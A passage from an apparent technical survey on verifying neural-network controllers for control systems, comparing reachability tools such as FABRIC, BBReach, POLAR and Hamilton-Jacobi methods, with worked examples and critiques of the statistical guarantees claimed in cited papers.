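On the unicycle, FABRIC is 4 to 8 times as fast as forward-only analysis for a single property, depending on the size of the controller. For both properties together, it is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, because it needs two runs where forward-only analysis needs one. The two FABRIC runs contain the same forward steps, so sharing these would presumably save more time. FABRIC replaces only three of the 50 forward steps, so most of the forward-only time must go into the end of the horizon, where one program has to cover many steps at once.

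The backward steps only add work on TORA. On attitude control, they help with safety but not with reaching the goal, probably because must-sets take so long to compute. Five backward steps with CRISP took about an hour and a half, and the resulting box had less than a thousandth of the goal's volume. A small box also makes the proof harder, since the whole forward enclosure has to fit inside it.

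May-sets work better. For the medium unicycle controller, the refined box after five steps had a volume of 42 and took 125 seconds to compute. HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, took 4,981 seconds to compute a box of volume 1,700, partly because its solver repeatedly timed out.

The backward search covers only states inside the operating domain, so it could miss a trajectory that leaves the domain and comes back. Its horizon is also still finite. The unicycle's domain, as printed, allows speeds only up to 1 although the car starts at 1.5, which is presumably a misprint.

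### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The methods so far take the controller as given. Tian and colleagues change it before training by adding a layer that divides the state space into a grid of boxes. This layer replaces each state with the bounds of its box, so the network computes the same control for all states in a box.

The tool, BBReach, can then work without the network's weights. It cuts the current set along the grid, runs the network once for each piece, and encloses the plant's motion under the resulting constant input. Finally, it merges neighbouring results to keep their number down.

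Suppose the one-dimensional example uses boxes of width 0.1, and the controller outputs minus the centre of the box. All states from 0.9 up to 1 then receive the input −0.95 and move to between 0.425 and 0.525. The piece keeps its width of 0.1, whereas a range enclosure of the original controller widened it to 0.15. The drawback is that the state no longer settles at 0. Starting from 0.01, for example, it alternates between 0.01 and −0.015 forever.

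Tian and colleagues compared training with and without the extra layer on seven control tasks and found similar rewards. The layer added at most eight seconds to training. Similar average rewards do not rule out small oscillations caused by the grid, like the one above. A finer grid reduces the oscillation but increases the number of pieces to verify.

BBReach verified all 28 combinations of task and network, compared with 24 for POLAR and 11 for Verisig 2.0, which cannot handle the 14 ReLU networks. But the other two tools analysed conventionally trained networks, so these figures reflect differences in training as well as in the tools. BBReach's running time hardly depends on network size. For cruise control with four layers of 100 tanh neurons, it took 15 seconds on one core, while POLAR took 677. On TORA with three layers of 20 tanh neurons, POLAR was about three times as fast as BBReach.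 The paper's largest speedup, a factor of 182, compares BBReach on 20 cores with POLAR on one, and falls to 21 for the same problem when each tool uses one core.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use backward sets to guide the training itself. They first plan a path around the obstacles. Around each point of the path, they compute a zonotope of states from which some permitted input leads into the next zonotope despite disturbances. They then train a separate network for each time step, on 70 sampled states, to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope.

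They tested this on a simple car model with three state variables, and control performance did not seem to suffer. In each of three cases, all 1,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target. The controller also succeeded from initial zonotopes enlarged by up to 30%, and from one state where an existing controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step found no valid input.

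The gain for verification is unknown, because Xu and colleagues did not run a reachability tool on the resulting controller. They consider such tools impractical over so many time steps, and instead use conformal prediction to derive a 99.9% guarantee from the simulations. This figure is the probability that one new run succeeds, averaged over all the test samples that might have been drawn, so it is not strong evidence that this particular controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs. One that fails in 0.2% of runs would still pass all 1,000 tests about 14% of the time.

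The zonotopes may make it possible to verify the long horizon one step at a time. To prove that the car follows the path, it is enough to show for each step that the network takes every state in one zonotope into the next. Errors would then not accumulate, just as they do not when a flowpipe returns to its initial set. A network trained on 70 states might fail this check at some step, but the failure would show which step needs more training.

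### Sensor errors and unmodelled dynamics

All these proofs ignore effects that the model leaves out, such as the LiDAR reflections in the racing-car study. To account for them, the engineer must add them to the model as unknown quantities with known bounds. Wind or friction becomes an extra term in the plant, and a sensor error becomes a difference between the true state and the state the controller reads.

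Suppose the controller in the one-dimensional example reads x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.1. POLAR's enclosure then takes [−1, 1] to [−0.825, 0.825] instead of [−0.75, 0.75]. This is still inside the initial set, so the proof still holds for all time. Repeating the step now shrinks the bound toward 0.3 instead of 0.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include sensor errors in a backward analysis that does not use flowpipes. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l along the trajectory from x between time t and the horizon T, if the errors are as harmful as possible. An initial state is safe if its value is positive. At the horizon V equals l, and at earlier times it satisfies

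min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, where H is the minimum of ∇V · f(x, κ(x + e)) over all permitted errors e.

H describes how the motion changes V under the worst error. The term l − V keeps V from exceeding the current distance to danger. A solver computes V backwards from T on a grid of states.

If κ is a neural network, the minimum is hard to compute, so Lin and colleagues bound the network's output with alpha-beta-CROWN and minimise over that range. This range enclosure preserves most of the link between state and control because each range covers only the readings possible at one grid state.

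Lin and colleagues' main example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measure the network's errors on simulated test images, rather than analysing the network itself, and choose bounds that contain a given share of the errors. The aircraft is safe from its starting point with bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors, but not with bounds that cover 99.7%. With the 99.7% bounds, the analysis identifies other steering gains that are safe.

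The 99.68% is the share of individual estimates on the test images that fell within the bounds, not the probability of staying on the runway. If the camera made ten independent estimates per second, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the 200 estimates made over 20 seconds fell outside the bounds. One such estimate would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply. The figure also doesn't account for weather or lighting missing from the test images.

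In a second example, a rover navigates in the dark, and its position error grows until it turns on its headlights. The analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without them. For an expert controller on this task, the analysis found many unsafe states that 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with version 2.0 of NNV on a simpler rover problem with a ReLU controller. NNV's backward sets were 1.9 times as large as theirs at a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. NNV boxed its sets after every step, so the wrapping effect explains much of the growth. The grid also has numerical error, and a sound proof would have to bound this error, as a flowpipe does with its remainder. The grid also limits the number of state variables. With 101 points per axis, the aircraft's three variables need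 about a million grid points, while the quadrotor's twelve would need about 10²⁴.
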